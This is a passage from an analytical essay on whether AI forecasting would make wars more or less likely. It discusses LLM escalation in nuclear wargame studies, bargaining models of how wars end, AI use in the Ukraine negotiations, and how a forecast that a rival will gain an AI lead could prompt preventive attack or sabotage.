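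GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six out of eight. This change is weak evidence about how leaders behave when they have to think quickly, because the deadline did not rush the model's reasoning. It gave a losing side one last chance to avoid defeat, with no later turns in which to suffer for taking it.

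The main reason to doubt the simulation is that its rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and territory usually decided the winner. Nuclear strikes weakened both sides' forces, but the destruction did not otherwise count against the winner. The two sides also could not end a game by agreeing to divide the territory. The simulation therefore left out most of the shared loss that makes a peaceful deal better than war, which may be why the models never made a concession.

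Models choose nuclear weapons far less often when researchers ask them single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them more often, 8% to 22% of the time depending on the model.

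The gap between under 2% and 95% is partly due to how the two figures are counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, nearly half of games of that length would involve nuclear use. The rules of the simulation may account for much of the rest.

One weakness of the single questions is that the models had to choose from a fixed list that left out options such as private messages and conditional offers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some of the arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation in all 14. Another weakness is that the researchers had no human answers for comparison.

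Research comparing models with people has had mixed results. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with groups of students in four simulations, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second.

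Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students were not clearly more cautious than the models. But students are not experienced officials, and the comparison uses only 63 of their decisions in the first round and 45 in the second.

Newer models therefore still escalate, but it is less clear that they do so more than people would. How much they escalate also depends on how researchers describe the task. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland, and all eight models escalated more when the scenario was about coercion, although the increase for Claude Opus 4.7 was small. Models may be less alarmist when they only assess a conflict. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) asked several models at 11 points during the US–Iran war whether it would become a global war. The models did not assume that it would,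 though they came to predict a regional war with worldwide economic effects.

### Can leaders get the advice they want?

A leader who dislikes an AI system's answer can ask again. Jensen and colleagues asked models each escalation question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions. For 24% of the escalation questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A leader who already favoured a nuclear threat could have kept asking until the model recommended one.

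Consulting several systems has the same weakness if leaders listen only to the answer they most want to hear. Suppose a war would certainly end in defeat, and each of five advisors has a 20% chance of wrongly predicting victory. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will predict victory. A leader who averaged the five forecasts would be much less likely to be misled.

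The wording of a question affected the advice, although none of these crisis experiments measured whether the models flattered their users. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear threats or strikes 4 to 8 percentage points more often. An official who already sees a crisis as a fight for survival will probably describe it that way to the advisor, and may get more aggressive advice.

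### Leaders who gain from a bad war

Even leaders who believe an accurate forecast may have reasons to ignore it. Suppose everyone knows that country A has a 30% chance of winning a war, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting. Any peaceful deal that gives A between 20% and 40% of what is in dispute would be better for both countries than war. But A's leader cares only about staying in office, and she will lose office if she accepts less than 50%.

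The leader would lose her job under any deal that B would accept, but she would keep it if her country won a war. The chance of winning is 30%, so she chooses war even though she knows her country will probably lose. She would still choose war if a better forecast lowered that chance to 5%.

A leader who is likely to lose power may choose a war with poor odds because victory could keep them in office. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* describes this motive and adds that some leaders go to war for the surge of patriotic support that often follows.

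Forecasts matter more to a leader who would be worse off after losing a war than after making a deal. Suppose staying in office is worth 1 to A's leader, a peaceful retirement is worth 0, and defeat would mean prison, worth −1. With a 0.3 chance of victory, war is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 to her, so she prefers to make a deal and retire. She would fight only if she thought her chance of winning was above 0.5. If she had wrongly put it at 0.6, an accurate forecast would prevent the war, provided she believed it.

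### Could voters hold them back?

Better forecasts might restrain a leader by changing other people's minds, even if they tell her nothing new. In the example, A's voters may insist on a share of at least 0.5 because they think their country would win easily. If they learned that their chance of winning was only 0.3, they would have good reason to accept a share of 0.3, since war would be worth only 0.2 to the country on average. The leader could then make peace and keep her job.

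Voters usually know much less about a crisis than politicians do, partly because studying foreign policy takes time and one vote rarely changes the outcome. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* suggests that cheap AI forecasts could narrow this gap and make leaders more accountable. The forecasts could also make threats less dangerous. If a rival government could predict what voters would support, a leader could make a believable threat in private, without a public vow that would be hard to take back. This would work only if public opinion were fairly stable.

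The essay also gives reasons for doubt. Politicians could use the same technology to manipulate voters, and each party could promote a forecasting system that suited it. Forecasts from prediction markets and experts have already become cheaper and easier to find, but public interest in foreign policy does not seem to have grown.

More accurate forecasts could also weaken opposition to a war. If an AI system correctly predicted a quick victory with light losses, voters who had opposed the war because they feared heavy losses might start to support it.

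Voters would usually see forecasts based only on public evidence. A leader who wanted to fight could claim that secret intelligence pointed to victory, and voters could not check the claim.

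## Could AI forecasting shorten a war that has begun?

AI forecasting could shorten a war that continues because one side still underestimates the other. Battles correct such mistakes slowly and with heavy losses, and a good forecast might correct them sooner. But the most destructive wars usually have other causes. Most work on AI in peace talks also consists of demonstrations that do not show whether AI helps end wars.

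### Battles as evidence

In the one-offer example, a refusal leads straight to a war that one side wins. Most real wars between states end in a negotiated deal, which suggests that leaders learn something by fighting that they could not learn by talking.

Suppose the war is a series of battles and B can make a new offer after each one. A strong A wins each battle with probability 0.8, and a weak A with probability 0.5. B initially puts the chance that A is strong at 30%, and will raise its offer from 0.4 to 0.7 once that estimate passes 60%. Each victory for A multiplies the odds that A is strong by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each defeat multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

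| What B has seen | B's estimate of the chance that A is strong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| A wins one battle | 41% |
| A wins two in a row | 52% |
| A wins three in a row | 64% |
| A loses one battle | 15% |
| An 80% accurate advisor classifies A as strong | 63% |
| An 80% accurate advisor classifies A as weak | 10% |

A has to win the first three battles to get the generous offer that quickly. If an AI advisor that is right 80% of the time classified A as strong before the first battle, that would have the same effect as those three wins.

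Even a strong A sometimes loses, and one defeat cancels about two victories, so a strong A would need about 7.5 battles on average to convince B. With the advisor, B would immediately make the generous offer to a strong A 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, the advisor would wrongly classify A as weak, and A would then need six straight victories, or about 15 battles on average. Overall, the advisor would cut the average to about 3 battles. It would also classify a weak A as strong 20% of the time, and B would then make a needless concession, but there would be no fighting.

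These numbers are illustrative, and the example leaves out much. The battles do not weaken either army, so neither side can collapse. B keeps using the 60% threshold from the one-offer game, although the chance to learn from another battle might change its best offer. The advisor's mistakes are unrelated to the results of the battles. B also learns nothing from A's refusals, as if a weak A would always turn down 0.4, hoping for 0.7.

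### What a refused offer reveals

*The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) analyses a model in which states learn from both battles and offers. Two states take turns proposing a division of the prize. After each refusal they fight a battle over one of several military objectives, and the side that refused makes the next proposal. A state that captures every objective takes the whole prize. Only one state knows how likely each side is to win a battle. If both knew, they would agree on the first offer and never fight.

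A state cannot easily fake a victory, so a weak state cannot pretend to be strong for long. But a single battle is limited evidence, because strong armies sometimes lose. Negotiating offers can reveal more than battles, though they are easier to manipulate. In a numerical example from Slantchev's 2006 correction to the article, a state thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is strong. It would win 15% of battles against a strong rival and 75% against a weaker one. If it loses one battle, its estimate of the chance that the rival is strong rises to 27%. If it instead makes an offer that only the weaker rival would accept, and the rival refuses, the estimate rises to 100%.

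The correction fixed an error in the original proof. The article had described a sequence of offers in which the rival soon revealed exactly how strong it was. In the corrected version, stronger and weaker rivals may both make demands they know the other side will reject, so for a while their demands reveal nothing about their strength. Slantchev maintains that his main conclusions still hold. The two sides settle once their expectations are close enough that further delay is not worthwhile, even if some secrets remain.

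He calls this the principle of convergence. The two sides only need to agree roughly on how likely the various outcomes are, and neither has to believe that it will lose. A forecast could therefore help end a war without predicting the winner.

The model also explains why a weak state might attack a stronger one that it has no hope of defeating. If the stronger state slightly overestimates the weak one, the weak state can fight a short war and get a better settlement than it otherwise would. An accurate AI advisor to the stronger state would remove that incentive.

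In Robert Powell's 2004 model, only the uninformed state makes offers. After each refusal, the two states can fight, and either may collapse. The uninformed state starts with a low offer that only weaker opponents accept, then raises it as its opponent keeps refusing.

Fearon and Jin (2021), in the draft paper *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, ask why the two sides don't go through this whole process in an afternoon if offers can follow one another quickly. The one-offer example suggests that this is because B has no reason to raise its offer quickly. When B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is strong, fighting to the end is worth an average of 0.31 to B, while the generous offer would leave it with 0.30. A weak A therefore cannot get the better terms just by waiting a few hours.

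When A's secret is its resolve instead, B has good reason to raise its offer soon after a refusal. In the first section's example, where A may count the harm from fighting as either 0.1 or 0.3, war is worth 0.3 to B in both cases and the generous offer leaves B with 0.5, so B would rather make that offer than fight on. Fearon and Jin find that when the secret is military strength, wars can last a long time under reasonable assumptions, and the chance of a settlement at any given point first falls and then rises again. In these models, an advisor that estimated strength would address the kind of secret that can prolong a war despite frequent offers.

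Evidence from battles, like a moderately accurate forecast, can lead a cautious government to make a low offer. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) proves that a few unreliable signals about relative strength can raise the risk of war, even though a very long series of them would lower it. If B is 70% sure that A is strong and then sees A lose one battle to a third country, its estimate falls to 48% and it switches to the low offer.

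### Do battles end real wars?

Strachan (2026) points out in *How do wars end?* that historians and political scientists have studied how wars end less than how they begin. In *Settling It on the Field*, Ramsay (2008) used US Army records of 379 battles between 35 pairs of opponents in 15 twentieth-century wars. For each battle, he asked whether it was the last between that pair.

The chance that a war ended was significantly related to the number of days the two sides had spent in battle, but not to the difference in how fast they were losing soldiers. This fits better with the idea that fighting provides information than with the idea that a war ends when one side suffers much more than the other. Wars were also less likely to end after a given battle when the side that had started the war was winning more battles than it lost, perhaps because success confirmed its expectations.

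Earlier negotiations or mediation had no detectable effect on whether a war ended, but Ramsay calls his measure of diplomacy poor. The battle records cover mainly Western countries and Israel, and they omit naval battles, including the Japanese victory at Tsushima in 1905. Long fighting also exhausts armies and treasuries, so the link between days of battle and peace does not prove that leaders were learning.

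In *Learning from the Battlefield*, Weisiger (2016) argues that leaders are more likely to settle after extensive fighting, and more willing to make concessions when their battlefield results have worsened. But some leaders have political reasons to keep fighting whatever they learn, and their country may have to replace them before it can make peace.

Weisiger's earlier book, *Logics of War* (2013), gives a reason to expect less from AI. It combines statistics on two centuries of wars between states with nine case studies. Leaders who went to war expecting an easy victory usually learned their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. The most destructive wars came from mistrust of the enemy's intentions.

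If he is right, AI forecasts would mostly shorten wars that would have been fairly short anyway. Suppose eight out of ten wars result from overconfidence and kill 5,000 people each, while the other two result from mistrust and kill 500,000 each. An advisor that halved the deaths in all eight wars of overconfidence would prevent 20,000 deaths, about 2% of the total. These numbers are invented, but a few enormous wars do account for a large share of war deaths.

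The war in Ukraine also shows that correcting a mistake may not end a war. Russian forces learned within weeks that they had badly underestimated Ukrainian resistance, yet in November 2026 the two countries were still fighting.

### Why fight on after the forecast?

Both sides can see who holds a town after a battle, but neither has much reason to trust the other's AI model. In the example, this distrust doesn't matter, because only B is mistaken and B can rely on its own advisor. When both sides are too optimistic, however, both have to change their minds, and each would suspect the other of adjusting its forecast to win concessions. A neutral model would still depend on secret data that the two armies chose to supply.

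AI might therefore be more useful for interpreting battles than for replacing them. Observers often disagree widely about what a battle shows, because reports from the front are confused. If an AI system could draw on details such as ammunition use and repair speed, each victory for A might multiply the odds that A was strong by 2.5 rather than 1.6. B would then make the generous offer after two straight victories by A instead of three.

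Resolve is harder to show without fighting. Slantchev argues that force persuades an opponent partly because only some states are willing to accept the losses it brings. A state that keeps fighting despite heavy losses therefore shows its resolve more convincingly than one that presents a favourable forecast, which it can do without losing anything. Defeat can also change resolve. Slantchev notes that early failure strengthened Britain's will to fight after Dunkirk in May 1940 but did not have that effect in France in June. A system given only the number of troops and aircraft each country had left could easily have missed this difference.

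The political scientist Dan Reiter argues instead that British leaders kept fighting after very discouraging news because they doubted that Hitler would keep any agreement. A more accurate estimate of German strength would not have removed that doubt.

Slantchev's model of convergence assumes that both sides will keep whatever deal they make. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, describes the opposite extreme, a war caused only by a commitment problem. Such a war ends when one side defeats the other, or when an outside event, such as a third country's intervention, makes a deal enforceable. He adds that most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, so commitment problems alone cannot explain them all.

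Some of the disputes in Ukraine are about the future. 24 Kanal's *Переговорщик Путина Дмитриев заявил, что консультируется с ИИ по поводу мирного соглашения* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 the American envoy Jared Kushner said Russia feared a concentration of forces near its borders, while Ukraine would not accept a deal without guarantees against another attack. Neither side could learn from a forecast of the next six months of fighting whether the other would keep its word five years later.

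Battles may also fail to reveal what an enemy wants. *Slow to Learn* analyses a war in which one side does not know how much of its territory the other wants to conquer, and finds that bargaining during the fighting does not fully reveal how ambitious the enemy is. An AI advisor that watched only the front line might have the same difficulty, since an army could begin with the same offensive whether it wanted one province or the whole country.

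Perfect information would not guarantee an early peace, even if neither side were tempted to cheat. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) models a war between states that know everything relevant about each other. Fighting only does harm and a peaceful agreement is possible, yet the states may still fight for a while, even though both would have been better off with some earlier deal than with the one that ends the war.

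Leaders who expect to lose office, or worse, if they sign a disappointing peace also have a reason to keep fighting, even if an accurate forecast shows that the war is going badly.

### AI in negotiations over Ukraine

The best-documented experiments come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. For its *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, researchers gave language models selected documents and asked them to explore ways to end the war in Ukraine. The researchers concluded that the models could quickly summarize the key documents related to a possible agreement. This shows that the models are useful for research, but it does not test whether either government would accept the results.

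A later CSIS project tried to find areas of agreement. According to WBGO (2025), its researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's negotiating position. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* identifies 20 issues, grouped under territory, security, economics and justice. Users of the accompanying *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* combine these issues into a draft treaty. The program shows whether Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would support, oppose or negotiate each item, and whether the whole draft meets each party's minimum level of satisfaction.

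Public documents are a poor guide to the bargaining range, meaning the deals both sides would accept. In an invented example, Russia would accept 50% of what is in dispute but publicly demands 80%, while Ukraine would concede 60% but publicly offers only 30%. An AI system that took both statements at face value would find no possible deal, although both sides would accept any split that gave Russia between 50% and 60%. Negotiators who knew the system was reading their statements would also have a new reason to exaggerate.

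AI systems also disagree about the prospects for peace. CSIS's *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* reports that when the small model GPT-4o-mini was asked what deal was most likely, its answers did not entirely match those of human experts. GZERO Media's *How three different AIs would solve the Ukraine war* asked three chatbots, soon after the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, for the odds that Ukraine would be at peace within a year. ChatGPT gave 10–15%, DeepSeek 15% and Mistral 30–40%. The war was still going on a year later, so the two lower forecasts were closer. One outcome is far too little to show that those systems were better forecasters, and such a forecast would not tell either government what the other would accept.

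In May 2025 Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS laboratory behind these projects, said that the practical use of AI in foreign policy was still at an early stage, according to Michigan Public's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025). By November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, a senior negotiator and Vladimir Putin's envoy, was publicly praising its use. He told a conference in Moscow that AI could draft a diplomatic agreement, and that a negotiator could then ask it how to make the text reflect Russia's position more fully and defend Russia's concerns more convincingly.

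Reports differ on whether Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy, has said he uses AI in the Ukraine peace talks. UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026) says that he uses it to work on the agreement. Gândul's *Emisarul de pace al lui Putin, Kirill Dmitriev, mizează pe inteligența artificială* points out that he was speaking about diplomacy in general and did not say whether he had used AI in the Ukraine talks. He also said that people must check AI output, according to Obozrevatel's *Важный инструмент* (2026).

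The use he described would not necessarily bring a deal closer. In the bargaining models, a war ends when the two sides' expectations converge, but an AI system that strengthens one side's arguments may not change either side's expectations. The system might help to find a deal if a negotiator instead asked it for the smallest change that would make the text acceptable to Ukraine.

### Mediators and monitors

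AI may be more useful to a mediator than to either side. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Mediation*, which draws on a workshop with the Doha Forum, notes that mediation teams are often small and short of time. AI could help them translate, summarize information, explore possible agreements and monitor compliance. It could also harm a mediation if one side thought the system was biased, if confidential information leaked, or if the mediator lost control of the process.

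Some tools are already in use. The University of Birmingham's *A new kind of peacemaker* describes AI systems from the company Hala Systems that have helped monitor ceasefires in Yemen and Ukraine, partly by analysing satellite images. It also describes how Lisa Schirch of the University of Notre Dame uses language models to support dialogue in Israel-Palestine and Afghanistan. The account of the monitoring comes from the company's chief executive, and neither example includes a measure of whether violence fell or a ceasefire lasted longer.

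Monitoring could help with commitment problems, which forecasts of battles do not address. Suppose a side would gain 0.2 by secretly breaking a ceasefire but lose 0.3 if the other side caught it in time to respond. If the chance of detection is 30%, cheating is worth 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.05 on average, so the ceasefire is unsafe. If AI raises the chance to 60%, cheating is worth −0.10. Again, the numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the victim could actually punish the cheater. Detection may not deter an army that has grown much stronger since the ceasefire.

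A mediator could also use AI to compare the two sides' secret limits. In the invented Ukrainian example, each government could confidentially give the system its true limit, and the system would report only whether a deal was possible. But if the system then proposed a split halfway between the two limits, each side would have a reason to misreport its own. If Russia claimed to need 0.58 instead of 0.5, the proposed share would rise from 0.55 to 0.59. If Ukraine also claimed that it could concede no more than 0.52, the system would wrongly report that no deal was possible.

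## Would a forecast that a rival will soon lead bring on an attack?

Such a forecast could bring on an attack even if it is accurate and both sides believe it. A state that expects to lose its advantage may attack while it still has it, because its rival cannot credibly promise to treat it generously later. But if the rival can gain the lead only by choosing to build something, it may decide not to build it when information is accurate, which would keep the peace.

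Before the First World War, German leaders worried about a future shift in power. Jagow, the secretary of state, later recalled a conversation in the spring of 1914 with Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff. Moltke told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years, and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Historians disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

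### Attacking with full information

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, B wins with probability 0.7, the winner takes both prizes, and each side loses 0.1. War is therefore worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B.

Next year A will be stronger, and B's chance of winning a war will be only 0.2. A war over the second prize would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B, so A needs to offer only 0.1 to avoid one. Even if A gives B all of this year's prize, B gets at most 1.1 from peace, so B attacks even though neither side has any secrets.

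A deal that gave B 1.4 over the two years and A 0.6 would have been better for both, since war is worth only 0.5 to A. But the deal would require A to hand over at least 0.4 next year. A could then get 0.7 by fighting, so it would not give up more than 0.3.

In Powell's general test, such a problem makes war certain if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could get by fighting. The test assumes that the rising state concedes as much as it credibly can. In this example, A would give B 0.3 next year instead of 0.1, making peace worth 1.3 to B, exactly as much as war. If B's chance of winning next year were 0.1 rather than 0.2, B would attack even if A conceded as much as it credibly could.

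The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose the rivals expect to bargain for many years, care almost as much about the future as the present, and would destroy 20% of the prize's value by fighting. Under Powell's test, war is certain if B's chance of winning drops by more than 0.25 in a single year. A fall from 0.7 to 0.2 in one year exceeds that threshold. If the same fall is spread evenly over four years, B's chance drops by only 0.125 a year, and A can compensate B along the way. The risk of war therefore depends on whether A pulls ahead gradually or all at once, which a forecast that A will lead within four years leaves out.

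Powell also discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the military balance only slightly, the states never fight. The rising state keeps asking for a little more, and the other always does at least as well by agreeing as by fighting. War can break out when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, makes one side much stronger. AI might have a similar effect if a slight lead allowed one country to automate its AI research and pull far ahead.

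### How an accurate forecast can start a war

Now suppose both sides think the shift is 50% likely. If it doesn't happen, B's chance of winning stays at 0.7 and a war next year would be worth 0.6 to B. Peace is therefore worth up to 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.35 to B, more than the 1.3 it expects from war, so B does not attack.

If both sides receive a correct AI forecast of whether the shift is coming, B attacks whenever the shift is forecast, so the forecast raises the risk of war from zero to 50%.

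| Chance of the shift, as both sides see it | Most that B can get from peace | Does B attack? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.60 | No |
| 50% | 1.35 | No |
| 60% | 1.30 | Indifferent |
| 80% | 1.20 | Yes |
| 100% | 1.10 | Yes |

An accurate forecast has the opposite effect if both sides start out 80% sure that the shift is coming. Without the forecast, B would attack. With it, B would not attack in the 20% of cases where no shift was coming.

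A forecast can start a war without being very accurate. If two rival states both begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that one will soon pull ahead, any system that is right more than 60% of the time will lead the other to attack whenever the system predicts that shift. At 70% accuracy, three in ten of those attacks would hit a rival that was not going to pull ahead.

Neither side gains from a public forecast in this example. Without one, A can keep the peace by giving B 1.3 on average and keeping 0.7. With one, B still gets 1.3 on average, either from war or from A's offer, while A's average falls to 0.6. The two governments might therefore agree not to commission a forecast. But B could get about 1.43 on average by getting one secretly, then accepting A's usual offer if no shift was coming and attacking if one was. A would then have reason to doubt that B was keeping the agreement.

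### When the rising state has a choice

In the example so far, A cannot avoid becoming stronger. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength, not from economic growth. Suppose A has to build a weapon to become stronger, and B can see it doing so. If A builds the weapon, B attacks, and A ends up with less than 0.5. A gets 0.7 if it holds back, so it does, and there is no war.

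B's information does not have to be perfect to deter A from building. Suppose building secretly lowers A's payoff by 0.1. If B finds out, it attacks and A ends up with 0.4. If B doesn't find out, A surprises it next year and ends up with 1.1. A does better to hold back if B's chance of finding out is above about 57%, but is tempted to build if the chance is lower.

B may attack even if it has looked for the weapon and found nothing. Suppose B starts out 80% sure that A is building one, and its inspectors would find a real programme half the time. After a failed search, B's estimate falls only to 67%. That is still above the 60% threshold, so B attacks, despite a 33% chance that A is not building the weapon. If the inspectors would find a real programme 80% of the time, a failed search would lower B's estimate to 44%, and B would not attack.

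Debs and Monteiro also conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to be fought against states that are not building weapons. A state that expects an easy victory will act on weaker evidence, and fear of such an attack may already have deterred many of the states it suspects.

They illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come closer to a nuclear weapon than Western intelligence agencies had realized. Iraq ended the programme that year but kept obstructing inspectors. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by early March 2003 they had reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded about two weeks later. American investigators afterwards found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

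The American government expected to win easily and thought that Iraqi nuclear weapons would be very dangerous, so under the theory it did not need to be certain that Iraq was building them before attacking. The inspectors' report was accurate, but it did not convince the government.

Scholars still disagree about how much the weapons mattered to President George W. Bush. If he mainly wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, better intelligence would not have prevented the war. Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt about his weapons. He told American interrogators that he had worried that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness to Iran, so information that might have reassured the United States could have encouraged Iran.

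### How close is the rival to finishing?

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can work on a nuclear weapon while another state watches its progress imperfectly. In the model, if the two don't reach a deal, the watching state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. Chance affects when the programme advances and when the other state notices, so the result can be a crisis over suspected progress, a mistaken attack or a weapon that takes everyone by surprise.

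Suppose B will attack its rival A only if it thinks A has more than a 60% chance of finishing a weapon within the year. B puts A's chance at 10% in the first year, 30% in the second and 70% in the third, so it waits two years and then attacks. If B's analysts mistook 30% for 70%, B would attack a year early, perhaps against a programme that was going to fail. If they mistook 70% for 30%, A might finish the weapon first. An AI system that estimated the date more accurately would make both mistakes rarer, but B would still attack in the third year.

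Bas and Coe prove in their online appendix that, in this model, the two states reach a settlement instead of fighting once the weapon exists.

Estimates of the completion date also affect whether the states can make a deal to stop the programme. In another article, Bas and Coe find that such deals are most likely when a nuclear programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to offer more to the state that is building the weapon. The threat of immediate conflict enforces a late deal, while only the threat of sanctions enforces an early one. A state that expects a generous late offer will refuse an early one and continue its programme. An AI forecast that both sides trusted could therefore make an early deal harder, if it convinced the rising state that it could soon demand more.

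Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* adds that better intelligence can have unintended effects, because a policy that discourages one country from seeking nuclear weapons may encourage another. One possible reason is that a government confident of spotting the final steps towards a weapon can leave an early programme alone, which makes starting one less risky.

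### Slowing the shift or shrinking the prize

A declining state could try to slow its rival down instead of attacking it. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) shows that sanctions can smooth out a shift in power that would otherwise lead to war. In the two-year example, suppose sanctions leave B with a 0.5 chance of winning next year instead of 0.2. Peace is then worth up to 1.4 to B. Even if imposing the sanctions reduces that by 0.05, B does better not to attack.

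The sanctions have to be strong enough to make peace worth more to B than attacking. If they raised B's future chance of winning only to 0.3, peace would be worth at most 1.15 and B would still attack. Peace Science Digest's *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace* summarizes research finding that moderate sanctions reduce the risk of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can increase it. Severe sanctions may convince the target that it is in decline. The American oil embargo of 1941 contributed to Japan's decision to attack before its fuel ran out. Restrictions on selling advanced chips could similarly slow a rival's AI progress, but overly severe ones could provoke the rival to attack.

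The rising state can also make an attack less worthwhile. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, analyse a rising state that keeps trade barriers it could remove. The barriers shrink the market the two states share, so the winner of a war would gain less. By "war" they mainly mean a trade war, fought with tariffs or embargoes, although the model could also apply to a military one.

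Suppose A's trade barriers reduce each year's prize from 1 to 0.4, and a war this year would make the barriers permanent. War is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.46 to B. If A and B stay at peace, A can safely remove the barriers next year, once it is stronger. B can get up to 0.4 this year and 0.1 next year, for a total of 0.5, which is slightly better than war. A can get 0.94 this way, compared with 0.5 if it removes the barriers now and B attacks.

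The barriers prevent the attack but waste 0.6 of the prize, three times what a war without them would destroy, and B can end up with 0.46 instead of 1.3. Barriers that reduced the prize only to 0.6 would not prevent the attack.

Liu and Wen apply their model to China and the United States. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, trade barriers fell and trade grew rapidly. China's economic power grew too, and in 2018 the United States began a trade war. Liu and Wen argue that higher barriers had helped to keep the peace before 2001. But they also list other reasons for the earlier peace, including the Cold War against the Soviet Union, the slower shift in power and American hopes that a richer China would become democratic. Their case study cannot separate the effect of the barriers from that of these other factors.

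American officials had expected China to rise. Mickey Kantor, President Bill Clinton's trade representative, recalled thinking that China would become the world's second-largest power. But according to Liu and Wen, the speed of China's rise surprised everyone. If their model is right, an accurate forecast of that speed could have led the United States to start a trade war earlier.

### Does AI progress happen by choice?

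Whether a forecast of an AI lead would be dangerous depends partly on whether the rising state could decide not to take the lead.

| Why A is becoming stronger | B has poor information | B has accurate information |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that A cannot stop | Peace if B thinks a large shift is unlikely | War if a large shift is coming |
| A programme that A could abandon | Possible attack, even if A has no programme | Peace, because A does not build |

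Much AI progress seems hard for a government to stop. Companies develop general models to sell to businesses and the public, and armed forces can use some of the same models to analyse satellite images or write software. To give up the lead, a government would have to hold back its own industry for years and convince its rival that it would continue to do so. Companies in a third country might then take the lead.

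A commercial lead does not automatically produce a military one, because governments must still decide whether to build weapons around AI and how to reorganize their armed forces to use it. A rival that saw these decisions being made could try to deter them. Detecting them may be harder than monitoring a nuclear programme, where inspectors can measure stocks of uranium. An army could start using an existing commercial model without building anything a satellite could photograph.

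A state-run project to build superintelligence would be closer to the case that Debs and Monteiro describe. A government would have to start and fund it, and could cancel it. A rival might be able to see the country's data centres but struggle to tell whether they were running a secret project or serving ordinary customers. The rival might then attack to stop a project that did not exist, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq.

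Even a deliberate project could be hard to give up if both sides could start one. In the example, A can safely hold back because B is not building the same weapon. If A suspects that B also has a secret project, holding back might leave A far behind, and A could decide that building is worth the risk of an attack. Each government would then need to know about the other's project and be able to reassure its rival about its own.

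The theory also predicts an attack only if the expected losses from fighting are small enough. In the two-year example, B would not attack if it expected to lose more than 0.4 by fighting, even if it were certain that A was about to pull ahead. A war between nuclear powers could easily cause greater losses than that. Nuclear weapons might therefore prevent a forecast from starting a war, but they would also weaken any threat to attack A for building AI. They might not prevent war if B thought that A's AI would soon be able to disable B's nuclear forces. B might also choose a less damaging response, such as a trade war or sabotage.

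A long AI race could lead to war even without a forecast that one side would win it. Powell describes how a state may fight because guarding against a threat would cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose A and B are evenly matched and each must spend 0.2 a year to keep up. Peace is worth 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6 to each over two years. If victory would end the need for this spending, a war now that cost each side 0.1 would be worth 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. Even a correct forecast that the race would continue for years with neither side pulling ahead could therefore give both a reason to fight.

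Uncertainty about AI progress may currently discourage attacks meant to prevent a commercial lead, because a government whose best forecasts differ by years has little reason to accept the certain harm of war. A more accurate forecasting system could remove that restraint. If the lead depended on a secret state project, however, the most useful system would show what a rival was building now. Governments could not easily have one kind of information without the other, because a count of a rival's chips helps them estimate both what it is doing today and when it might take the lead.

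## Would states really attack or sabotage a rival's AI projects?

A state is more likely to sabotage a rival's AI project secretly than to bomb it. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack could harm the attacker more than falling behind would. Some strategists hope the threat of sabotage will keep the peace by persuading both sides not to try for a commanding lead.

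### Sabotage as a deterrent

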